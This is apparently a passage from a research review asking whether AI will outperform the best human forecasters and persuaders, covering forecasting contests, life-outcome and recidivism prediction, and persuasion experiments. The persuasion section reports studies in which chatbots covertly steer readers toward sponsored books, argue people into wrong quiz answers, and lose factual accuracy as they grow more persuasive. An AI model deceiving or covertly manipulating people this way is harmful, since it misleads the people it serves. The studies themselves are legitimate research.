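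In a war, the enemy hides information the commander needs, blocks access to what the commander wants to change, and deliberately acts in ways the commander's model doesn't predict. A small push can steady a laser, but in a war it may provoke a response that makes the situation less stable. Weather has no opponent working against control, but its size makes control difficult. People can influence it a little by seeding clouds, but AI Impacts notes that controlling it would mean adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainties grew.

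AI could reduce some of these obstacles more than others. A system that tracked prices and deliveries hour by hour could shorten the delay in economic feedback and might build a better local model. But it could not change interest rates unless a central bank let it, and it would need weapons and supply lines to act on an enemy's army. AI systems' gains from measuring and correcting faster than anyone else therefore depend heavily on what people let them observe and operate.

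## Whether the best human forecasters are near the limit

Most people who forecast elections or wars can't influence them, so they can outdo other forecasters only by being more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor chose this kind of forecasting as a test and predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at it. Two public contests now compare AI systems with some of the best human forecasters. By late 2026, neither contest had shown a clear difference between them.

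### How the contests work

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports on a contest that the Forecasting Research Institute runs between AI systems and superforecasters. Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a computer generates from public records such as stock prices, economic statistics and data on armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and often concern one-off events. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, because language models are especially good at looking up data and working out base rates.

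The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered other questions since then, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market's own price on the day the forecasts were due, as *The Copier Line* explains (Dominus, 2026). On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100. Their adjusted score is therefore −0.017, and any score below zero beats the market. ForecastBench converts these scores to an index on which perfect foresight earns 100 and always saying 50% earns 50.

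Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series of tournaments called *FutureEval*, with a new one every four months. Developers enter bots that use language models to research and answer questions. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. Others had numerical answers, such as the average American petrol price in April, or several options, such as where March would rank among the warmest on record.

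Ten professionals, whom Metaculus chooses for their past accuracy and clear reasoning, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing what the professionals had said.

Metaculus compares the professionals with a team of the ten bots that did best on the remaining questions. On a yes-or-no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The bots' score is 100 × ln(p/q), where p is the probability the bots gave to what happened and q is the probability the professionals gave it. A score of zero is a draw. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals gave 63%, the bots score 100 × ln(60/63), or about −4.9.

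### Results up to December 2026

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

A score of −20 means that when the professionals gave the actual outcome a 50% probability, the bots typically gave it about 41%. At −0.26, the bots gave it 49.9%. The bots showed no clear improvement over the first four tournaments, but by spring 2026 they had closed almost all of the gap with the professionals.

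The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which Metaculus published on 1 December. The p-value is 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much through luck about 94% of the time. The interval in the last row follows from that p-value and is consistent with a real lead of about six points for either side.

Individual professionals still did better than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. The teams may have nearly drawn despite this because the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so each may already have had much of the benefit of the group. The bots got that benefit only after Metaculus combined their answers. Combining helps only when the bots are good; a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

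The professionals also did better on 64% of the spring questions, but when the bots did better, they tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numeric questions and behind on the other two kinds, though the samples were small.

ForecastBench provides similar evidence. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several AI systems had probably become as accurate as the superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and has several language models make forecasts. Another model then examines their reasoning and settles on a probability. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The figure was about 15% for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

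*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported parity with expert forecasters on ForecastBench. An AI system has since ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. The institute thinks its overall results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. People took the first two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. On 20 August a bot was in first place, and bots held five of the top ten spots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) compares such results to exhibition matches because they are less rigorous than a direct comparison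 of teams. The autumn Cup closes on 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus (2026).

### Is the human benchmark fair?

Good Judgment objected to the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast* (2026). The company sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a stake in the answer, but its main complaint is sound. AI systems keep improving, while the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters also hardly updated their answers and worked largely alone, although experiments have shown they do better in teams. Good Judgment adds that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are really dataset questions.

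The Metaculus tournaments avoid most of these problems. The professionals answer new questions each time and can discuss them, and the bots have caught up there too. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's earlier reports that professionals were beating bots by a large margin, because Metaculus did not publish the spring analysis until September. Good Judgment's remaining objection is that Metaculus asks only about the near future. A bot that matches professionals on questions about the next few months might do worse than they do on events five years away, or nobody might do well on those.

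Some features of the comparison favour people. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that it compared single language models with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. Cassi partly avoids this disadvantage by combining several models. De Neufville also notes that top forecasters now use AI for research and analysis. If the Metaculus professionals do so, the bots are matching people who already have some help from AI.

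The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Its results would replace the old benchmark, but Good Judgment expects them to go out of date in the same way.

### How much of the skill is in the market price

Contestants on ForecastBench see a market's price from ten days before the due date, so they can do fairly well by copying it. Dominus reports that the institute's own test models score 51.5 on the index without the price, which is hardly better than always answering 50%. With the price they score 68.1, but submitting it unchanged would have scored about 70.9. In August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6.

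Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, two entries, Cassi and the superforecasters, did significantly better. But about 90 entries were close enough to the market to look better by luck, and luck alone would produce about two such results.

This doesn't show that those two merely got lucky. Other people had singled them out before Dominus ran the tests, so it is reasonable to test them without the correction. Cassi beat the market by 0.022 and the superforecasters by 0.017, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The test was also harder than the headline suggests, because Dominus compared forecasts with the price on the due date. That price reflects ten more days of news and scores about 0.008 better than the one contestants saw,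 so an entry could improve on the price it saw and still fail. The institute defends this choice by saying that the systems have their own tools for finding newer information.

If the superforecasters' lead is real, their error was about 17% lower than the market's on those questions, so the market was not at the limit. But the interval for their lead runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the improvement could be trivial or large. Half of all the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, where nobody can improve much on a sound price.

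*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, studied 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It found that leading language models added almost no information to the market price, and that larger models added no more than smaller ones. In the one round with human forecasts, the superforecasters added at least ten times as much as the models. Cassi's margin over the market suggests that the best specialised systems may now add more than these models did.

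In a test described by Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI system did as well as the market but, according to its own explanations, relied heavily on market trackers, which shows how a system can match a market without adding information of its own. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market probability was in the low 90s. That is only one decision, and a forecast of 100% earns the best possible score whenever the event happens, even if 95% would have been wiser.

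### Simple rules and crowds

*Prediction Without Markets*, the 2010 football study that Reeves co-wrote, also looked at film takings, where a prediction market beat a simple statistical model by about 6%. Both this figure and the football betting market's 3% advantage over a simple rule are differences in root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of a miss and gives extra weight to large ones.

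Football teams may be too evenly matched to be a fair test, so the study looked separately at games between a winning team and a losing one, which made up 37% of the data. A model based only on which team was at home missed the final margin by 15.1 points. Adding the teams' recent records reduced this to 13.5, and the two betting markets were still only slightly better, at 13.0 and 13.2.

Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that the size of the improvement depends on the starting point. He calculates that, over all the games, moving from the simple rule to the market helped half as much as learning how good the two teams were. For films, the crudest rule predicts that every film will earn the average of $8.1 million. The simple model already uses the number of screens showing the film and how often people search for it, which is enough to distinguish a Disney blockbuster from a small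 independent film. A further 6% improvement on that model, measured on a logarithmic scale, is a respectable gain.

World events also seem to be more predictable than football. In the sports data, Alexander puts the Brier score gap between an uninformed forecast and the best human one at about 0.04. The corresponding gap on Metaculus is 0.13, so the professionals have removed about three times as much error as would seem possible from the football figures. The football limit therefore can't be applied directly to geopolitics, but this comparison doesn't show how much more error the professionals could remove.

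EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, over periods ranging from hours to years. Overall, events happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but in some highly consequential areas the crowds' probabilities were consistently too high or too low.

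A forecaster can be well calibrated and still have a lot of room to improve, since even someone who always gives the base rate is well calibrated. But the consistent errors show that the crowds were not at the limit in at least those areas, because a forecaster who knew about the errors could correct them without learning anything new about the events.

### How much room Alexander expects

Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters, and a 30% chance that it will plateau at or slightly above their level. He also tries to estimate how high the limit is, using a scale on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scores 0.

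On this scale, always saying 50% earns about −20 and perfect foresight would earn 100. The best general-purpose model scores 20, the best specialised AI system 30, professional forecasters 35, and the best human team between 40 and 50. Alexander says that many of these figures are approximate and some are his guesses. He makes three estimates of the highest score AI could reach, each by analogy with an earlier advance.

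For his lowest estimate, he assumes that the best possible AI would beat the best people by as much as prediction markets beat simple models in the 2010 study. That lead converts to a score of 56 on his scale.

Another estimate uses Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally accurate forecasters with good tools. By the team's own account of its record, it would score about 50, 15 more than the professionals. Another 15-point gain would bring the score to 65.

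The highest estimate comes from chess. When a computer first beat the world champion in 1997, a handicap of one pawn was enough to restore the human lead. Programs can now give up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this to three and treats it as three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster. Applying the same multiple to the gap between Samotsvety and the professionals gives about 85. Some readers of his draft objected that chess suits AI unusually well because programs can practise against themselves. He answers that he uses chess only to judge how far the best people fall short of perfect play, not how easily a machine could reach it.

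To show what these scores would mean in practice, he imagines a prediction market at 50% on an event that later happens, and calculates the average probability the AI would have assigned to that event.

| Basis of the estimate | Highest score | AI's average forecast for events that happen | Implied fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets against simple models | 56 | 54% | 0.02 |
| Samotsvety against professionals | 65 | 56% | 0.03 |
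| Programs against people at chess | 85 | 62% | 0.06 |

The last column follows if both the market and the AI are well calibrated. Suppose the AI can sort questions priced at 50% into two equal groups, with chances of 64% and 36%. Of the events that happen, 64% come from the first group, so the AI's average forecast for events that happen is 0.64 × 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.36, or about 54%. The AI's expected Brier score is 0.64 × 0.36, or 0.23, compared with the market's 0.25. An average gain of four percentage points can therefore mean that the AI disagrees with the market by 14 points on every question. For the highest estimate, the two groups would have chances of about 75% and 25%.

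These figures depend heavily on poorly supported inputs. A reviewer told Alexander that Samotsvety would probably score nearer 40 in messier conditions. Its lead over the professionals would then be 5 points instead of 15, and the second and third estimates would become about 45 and 50 to 55. Alexander also warns that equal distances on the scale don't represent equal progress, and says he relied partly on AI for the arithmetic.

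A deeper problem is that each estimate assumes that another advance the size of a past one is possible. The method is a reasonable way to guess how large the next improvement might be if there is one, but it would have given a score above the human level even if people had already reached the limit.

Alexander also admits that a single figure can't represent the large differences between questions. Someone who fully understood both AI and economics might be able to predict almost perfectly whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, while a match between equal teams would still be close to a coin toss. If so, contests whose questions resolve within months may miss the questions with the most room for improvement. But nobody can score a forecast about 2050 for decades, and such questions may depend on political accidents that no theory would predict.

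### What parity leaves undecided

AI systems started well below the best human forecasters, so they would match them at some point whether they then stopped there or went on to surpass them. A score equal to the professionals' therefore fits both of Alexander's outcomes. To tell the two apart, we need to see how the scores change as the models improve.

The results of the two most recent Metaculus tournaments are too uncertain to show whether the bots are starting to plateau. The bots gained almost 19 points between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and then only one point by summer. Alexander estimates that AI forecasters generally improve by 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale, which would be 3.6 points over four months. Wilson's p-value of 0.784 for the latest change implies a standard error of about that size, so the one-point gain is consistent with both steady progress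 and no progress.

If bots kept gaining at that rate on new questions that professionals also answered, they would soon have a lead too large to explain by luck. At 0.9 points a month, they would take about two years to go from the professionals' 35 to Alexander's lowest estimate of 56. A lead of that size would show that the professionals had been well short of the limit, unless the bots had important information that the professionals lacked.

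A plateau would be harder to interpret. Suppose several generations of models improved greatly at other work but stayed two or three points ahead of the professionals. People might then be close to the limit, or the models might have stopped improving at forecasting for another reason, such as having too few past events to learn from. The case for a limit would be stronger if systems with different designs and training all stopped at the same score and none improved with more research time or computing, although they could still share a blind spot.

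The bots don't yet seem to be at their limit. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people, but has since changed his mind. He thinks people often use judgment because proper analysis would take too long, while an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Yet bots still fail to open some web pages that people can read, and they sometimes misapply probability. If they can match professionals despite these mistakes, fixing them should put the bots ahead, though perhaps not by much.

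The differences between the two teams' forecasts offer another clue. Two forecasters who made perfect use of the same information would state the same probability. If equally accurate forecasters disagree, at least one of them has made an error, and averaging their answers will do better than either. Suppose that one says a, the other says b, and the outcome is x, which is 1 or 0. Then

((a + b)/2 − x)² = ½(a − x)² + ½(b − x)² − ¼(a − b)².

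The last term is the gain from averaging. If the forecasters differ by 10 percentage points, the average forecast scores 0.0025 better than they do on average, whatever the outcome. If they differ by 20 points, it scores 0.01 better.

The spring interval implies that the gap between the bots and the professionals varied by about 18 points from question to question, roughly the difference between giving an outcome 50% and giving it 60%. If that were typical of the yes-or-no questions, averaging the two teams' forecasts would lower the Brier score by about 0.0025, or about an eighth of the improvement in Alexander's lowest estimate. This figure is rough, because the numeric questions may account for much of the variation and the bots may have seen some later news. The real room for improvement could be much larger, because averaging can't remove mistakes that both teams make.

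## Predicting and persuading individual people

Forecasting contests mostly cover elections, prices and wars. Doctors, judges and lenders need forecasts about individual people, and these are often surprisingly inaccurate. Much of the difficulty seems to come from limited data. Persuasion also deals with individuals, and Narayanan and Kapoor's second prediction is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

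### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children and their families when the child was 15, including the child's school grades, eviction and the loss of a job. The data came from a survey of thousands of families with a child born around 2000 in 20 large American cities. Teams could use 12,942 variables collected between the child's birth and age 9. For grades, they could learn from the results of 2,121 children, and the organisers held back other children's results to score the predictions.

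The organisers scored entries by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect prediction. The best entry for grades scored 0.19, which means its squared error was 19% lower than from predicting the average, and its typical miss was about 10% smaller. Across the six outcomes, the best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model with four variables.

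The size of the errors depended heavily on which family the teams were predicting and very little on their method. This could be because the survey lacked the facts that mattered for the families they predicted badly, or because all the teams learned from the same cases and there were too few of them.

### What more data could fix

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the interview study that included Charles, separates these two explanations. Suppose the grades of children with identical survey answers vary, with variance V. A forecaster who knew the true average for such children would have an expected squared error of V, the irreducible part. A forecaster who has to estimate the average from n earlier children has an expected squared error of V + V/n. That error is 5% above the minimum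 with 20 earlier children and double the minimum with one.

Eleven yes-or-no questions can sort people into 2,048 groups, or about one group for each of the 2,121 children, and the survey had nearly 13,000 facts. Statistical methods get around the shortage of matching children by assuming that similar children have similar outcomes, but they can be wrong about which similarities matter. Surveying more families reduces the learning error and leaves the irreducible error unchanged. Asking more questions can make predictions better or worse, because it reduces the irreducible error but can increase the learning error as fewer families share the same answers.

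A better questionnaire might have improved the prediction for a girl whom Lundberg and colleagues call Lola. Her mother dabbled in illegal activities when Lola was young, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning, and using her grandparents' address allowed her to attend a better school. The best algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.04, but she reported 3.75. Another girl, Hennessey, said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That put her in the same category as children with much milder problems, though her mother sometimes threw her out or called the police. Her predicted average was 2.71, but she reported 1.25. No survey at age 9 could have improved the prediction for Bella, whose father later died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school.

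The interviews suggested no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. For example, a wealthy family from another state mentored one child, and a landlord built a home gym for another. These explanations also came after the grades were known, when it is easy to find reasons for them. Only predictions made in advance could show how much knowing about Lola's neighbour would have helped.

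Nobody knows how much of the error in the Challenge was learning error, so it is unclear how much better a more intelligent forecaster could have done with the same survey. Expert knowledge can make up for a shortage of cases, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that such knowledge about the course of people's lives exists yet. A superhuman AI might acquire it from other sources. It could also collect facts like those about Lola by interviewing every family instead of giving them all the same form, but neither ability would have let it predict the death of Bella's father.

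The Challenge predates today's language models, and results for other outcomes vary with the data. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* tried to predict individuals' lifespans from basic social and demographic facts. The best algorithm had an R² of 0.013 and predicted lifespans between 76 and 82 years for most people. Language models did much better in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, which used essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The models' predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment.

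Free text preserves details that a multiple-choice question loses, so some prediction error that looks irreducible with survey data may disappear when a language model can read what people write. However, an essay is also a direct sample of its writer's ability, so predicting education well from essays doesn't show that the model could predict a job loss or an eviction.

### Who will reoffend

Courts make high-stakes predictions about individuals when they decide whom to release. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared untrained people with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. They recruited 400 people online and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants that listed sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. The participants guessed who would commit another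 crime within two years and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their guesses were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

Dressel and Farid also found that a simple formula using two facts did nearly as well as COMPAS, which they said used 137. COMPAS's maker, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 play no part in the risk score. Either way, if two facts contain nearly all the useful information in a description, anyone who weighs them sensibly will come close to the best accuracy that description allows.

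Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and then changed the conditions. Their 645 participants made 32,250 predictions using four sets of records. Under conditions like the original ones, people were again nearly as accurate as COMPAS (64% compared with 65%). The algorithms did better than people on the other three sets.

Feedback made participants much more accurate. In one set of defendants, police rearrested only 11% for a violent crime. Participants who learned the result after each guess were right 83% of the time, compared with 60% for those who didn't. Both groups overestimated the risk, even though Lin and colleagues had told them how rare rearrest was. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. Judges often learn the outcome late or never, so their situation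 is more like that of the group without feedback.

Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how well people and algorithms could rank defendants by risk. For two sets of records, they gave some participants ten more facts about each defendant, such as employment and drug use. In one set, 9% of people returned to prison. The half that participants ranked riskiest included 58% of those who returned, compared with the 50% expected from a random half. The figure was 74% for an existing risk-assessment tool and 80% for a simple statistical model. With only the five original facts, people had ranked defendants about as well as the algorithms. The extra facts improved the statistical model's ranking but hardly helped the people.

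People can thus predict nearly as well as possible from a few clear facts, but fall behind when they have many to weigh. This is weak evidence about how AI compares with trained people using simple tools, the comparison Narayanan and Kapoor make for forecasting, because the participants were not judges and the statistical model that beat them was itself a simple tool that any court could use. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed the new results, but that both sides agreed neither people nor algorithms were close to perfect.

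### AI against expert persuaders

A persuader can adjust step by step because each reply gives some sign of whether the last argument worked. This doesn't require knowing where someone will be in six years, just as the keeper of the insects corrected their numbers without a long forecast. Early comparisons of language models with human persuaders gave mixed results, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributed much of the variation to differences in context.

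More recent experiments have used stronger opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that recruited 6,923 people in all. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with that group.

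| Persuaders | Preparation | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters | A further 8 hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | An instruction to argue with information | About 13 |

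The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved opinion, and read what the AI would have said at any point, but it produced no statistically significant improvement. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each human persuader's effect separately and found that nobody reached the AI average, with the best at 9.9 points.

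The experts were therefore well short of the limit in this setting, and speed seems to be the main reason. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human reply length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

They suggest that speed helps because it lets the AI make more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation (inferred from the reported gains from coaching) and still did as well as the slowed AI.

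Arguing by text message apparently rewards speed as chess does, although Narayanan and Kapoor thought few real tasks would. The AI's speed matters to the person being persuaded even if its arguments were more numerous than a debater's but no better, since nobody who deploys such a system has to slow it down. However, the experiment held the human persuaders back by disabling copying and pasting and by not letting them type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers with prepared answers might close some of the gap, and so might persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, since everyone in the experiment was a stranger.

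Most of the effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could not be distinguished from zero.

### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. The gains showed no clear sign of levelling off, as they presumably would if persuasion had a low ceiling and the models were approaching it. But each further gain takes far more computing, just as extending the forecast of a chaotic system takes far finer measurement. If the trend continued,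 doubling the average effect of 9.4 points would take about 800,000 times as much computing.

The trend is also less certain for the most advanced models. Among models that AI companies had trained for conversation by their own methods, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase, with a margin of error that included both no gain and the full 1.6 points.

Other changes raised persuasiveness with less computing. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently the same size but with different later training, differed by 3.5 points. That exceeds the gain expected from a hundredfold increase in computing. Telling models to argue with facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 replies would change someone's mind most. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points for freely available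 models and made a small one about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a system combining the best options could shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start. They didn't find the hard psychological limit on persuasion that some theories propose, though one may still exist. They did find that gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

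### From opinions to actions

People can change a survey answer without effort, and an AI system's success at getting them to do so is a poor guide to its success at changing their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI system raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign.

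The AI increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, which is close to the opposite of making people act against their own interests.

The fourth experiment in the study of expert persuaders tested behaviour directly. Eighteen professional canvassers competed with an AI system, Claude Opus 4.6, to raise money for Save the Children. Their firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity over seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, those who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found that language models outperformed people at writing donation appeals, again for small everyday acts of giving.

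Narayanan and Kapoor point out that people often give to charity unprompted, which is a good reason not to treat donating as giving up one's own interests. But this doesn't explain why the AI raised three times as much extra money as the canvassers, since both were asking equally generous people. The result counts against any general claim that trained people match AI at persuasion. However, donations of a few pence are little evidence of whether the AI or the canvassers could persuade someone to hand over their savings. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

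A seller may want to recommend something other than what suits the buyer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) let 2,012 readers choose an e-book and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When an ordinary search page put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did, and clear "Sponsored" labels lowered this only to 55.5%. When the chatbot was told to hide its aim, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and few people noticed the steering.

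These readers may have lost nothing, though. Salvi and colleagues chose the sponsored books at random, so they were no worse than the others on average. People were about as likely to keep their book rather than take a dollar whether or not a chatbot had promoted it. The experiment included no human salespeople, so it can't show whether a good bookseller would have done as well.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) studied higher-stakes topics with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for one of two investment funds, for one of two food supplements, or for or against a public policy. Participants then decided whether to commit some of a small bonus. In the finance task, they were more likely to do so after talking to the model than after reading cards that argued for one side. There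 was no significant difference in money committed in the other two tasks. The researchers invented the funds and supplements because they considered it unethical to cause real harm. They too had no human persuaders for comparison.

### When following the advice costs money

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the prediction, because its participants lost money when the persuader misled them. In the main experiment, 1,242 people either took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, earning money for correct answers, or earned money by persuading a quiz taker to give an assigned answer. Some quiz takers had an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as their persuader. Each question's assigned answer was randomly chosen to be right or wrong.

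People who took the quiz alone were right 70% of the time. When a human persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 62%, and when Claude did, it fell to 55%. But Claude's advantage shrank during the quiz. Its overall success rate was about 13 points higher than the human persuaders' on the first question and, on the fitted trend, only about 4 points higher on the tenth. People who had seen through one of Claude's false arguments were less likely to follow its advice afterwards, which did not happen with the human persuaders.

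This experiment differs in two ways from the situation in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no special training, and the quiz takers believed they were choosing the answer that would earn them money. The phrase "against their own self-interest" could cover both deceiving people about what is good for them and getting them to do something they know is bad for them. Fraud usually works by deception, so a reading that excluded deception would make the prediction easier to defend but less relevant to safety.

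None of these experiments compares AI with trained persuaders when giving in would mean losing a large sum or a job, or revealing a secret. They also don't test people with a duty to resist, such as an employee who guards a password. Researchers cannot ethically cause serious harm, but they could get closer to these conditions without it. They could promise each participant a bonus worth a week's wages for refusing a request, then have AI systems and professional negotiators try to persuade participants to agree to it. Participants would know the terms beforehand and would lose only the bonus if they gave in.

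## Whether a small advantage grows with repetition

Forecasting contests and persuasion experiments measure an average advantage per question or conversation. The case for lasting human parity also depends on a small advantage on one decision staying small over thousands of decisions. Luck limits how accurately anyone can predict a single event, but over many events good and bad luck partly cancel, while a consistent advantage adds up.

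### Winning 51% of the time

Suppose a bettor stakes one unit on each of a series of even-money bets and has a 51% chance of winning each. The average gain is 0.51 − 0.49, or 0.02 units per bet, so the expected gain after n bets is 0.02n. If the bets are independent, the standard deviation, which measures the typical effect of luck, is about √n, which grows more slowly than the expected gain.

| Bets | Expected gain (units) | Standard deviation (units) | Chance of being ahead |
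|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 98% |

This bettor is hard to tell from someone tossing a coin after one bet, or even a hundred, but is almost certainly ahead after 10,000. Halving the advantage quadruples the number of bets needed to reach the same confidence.

An advantage this small would barely show on a forecasting leaderboard. If an event has a 51% chance, a forecaster who says 51% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 lower than one who says 50%. Larger gaps can also disappear in a short contest. On a test by FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, its best system beat the runner-up by 0.005 over 2,386 questions, a gap too large to attribute to luck. Yet the company's bot has finished anywhere from 1st to 17th in two-week tournaments.

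### The Kelly rule

Equal stakes waste part of the advantage, because a bettor who has been winning can afford to bet more. The Kelly rule, which John Kelly published in 1956, is to stake a fixed share of current wealth, chosen to make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. At even money, staking a share f multiplies wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. With a probability p of winning, the logarithm of wealth therefore grows on average by

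p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

per bet. This is greatest when f = 2p − 1, which is 2% for a bettor who wins 51% of the time. For a contract that costs q and pays 1 if the event happens, the share is (p − q)/(1 − q).

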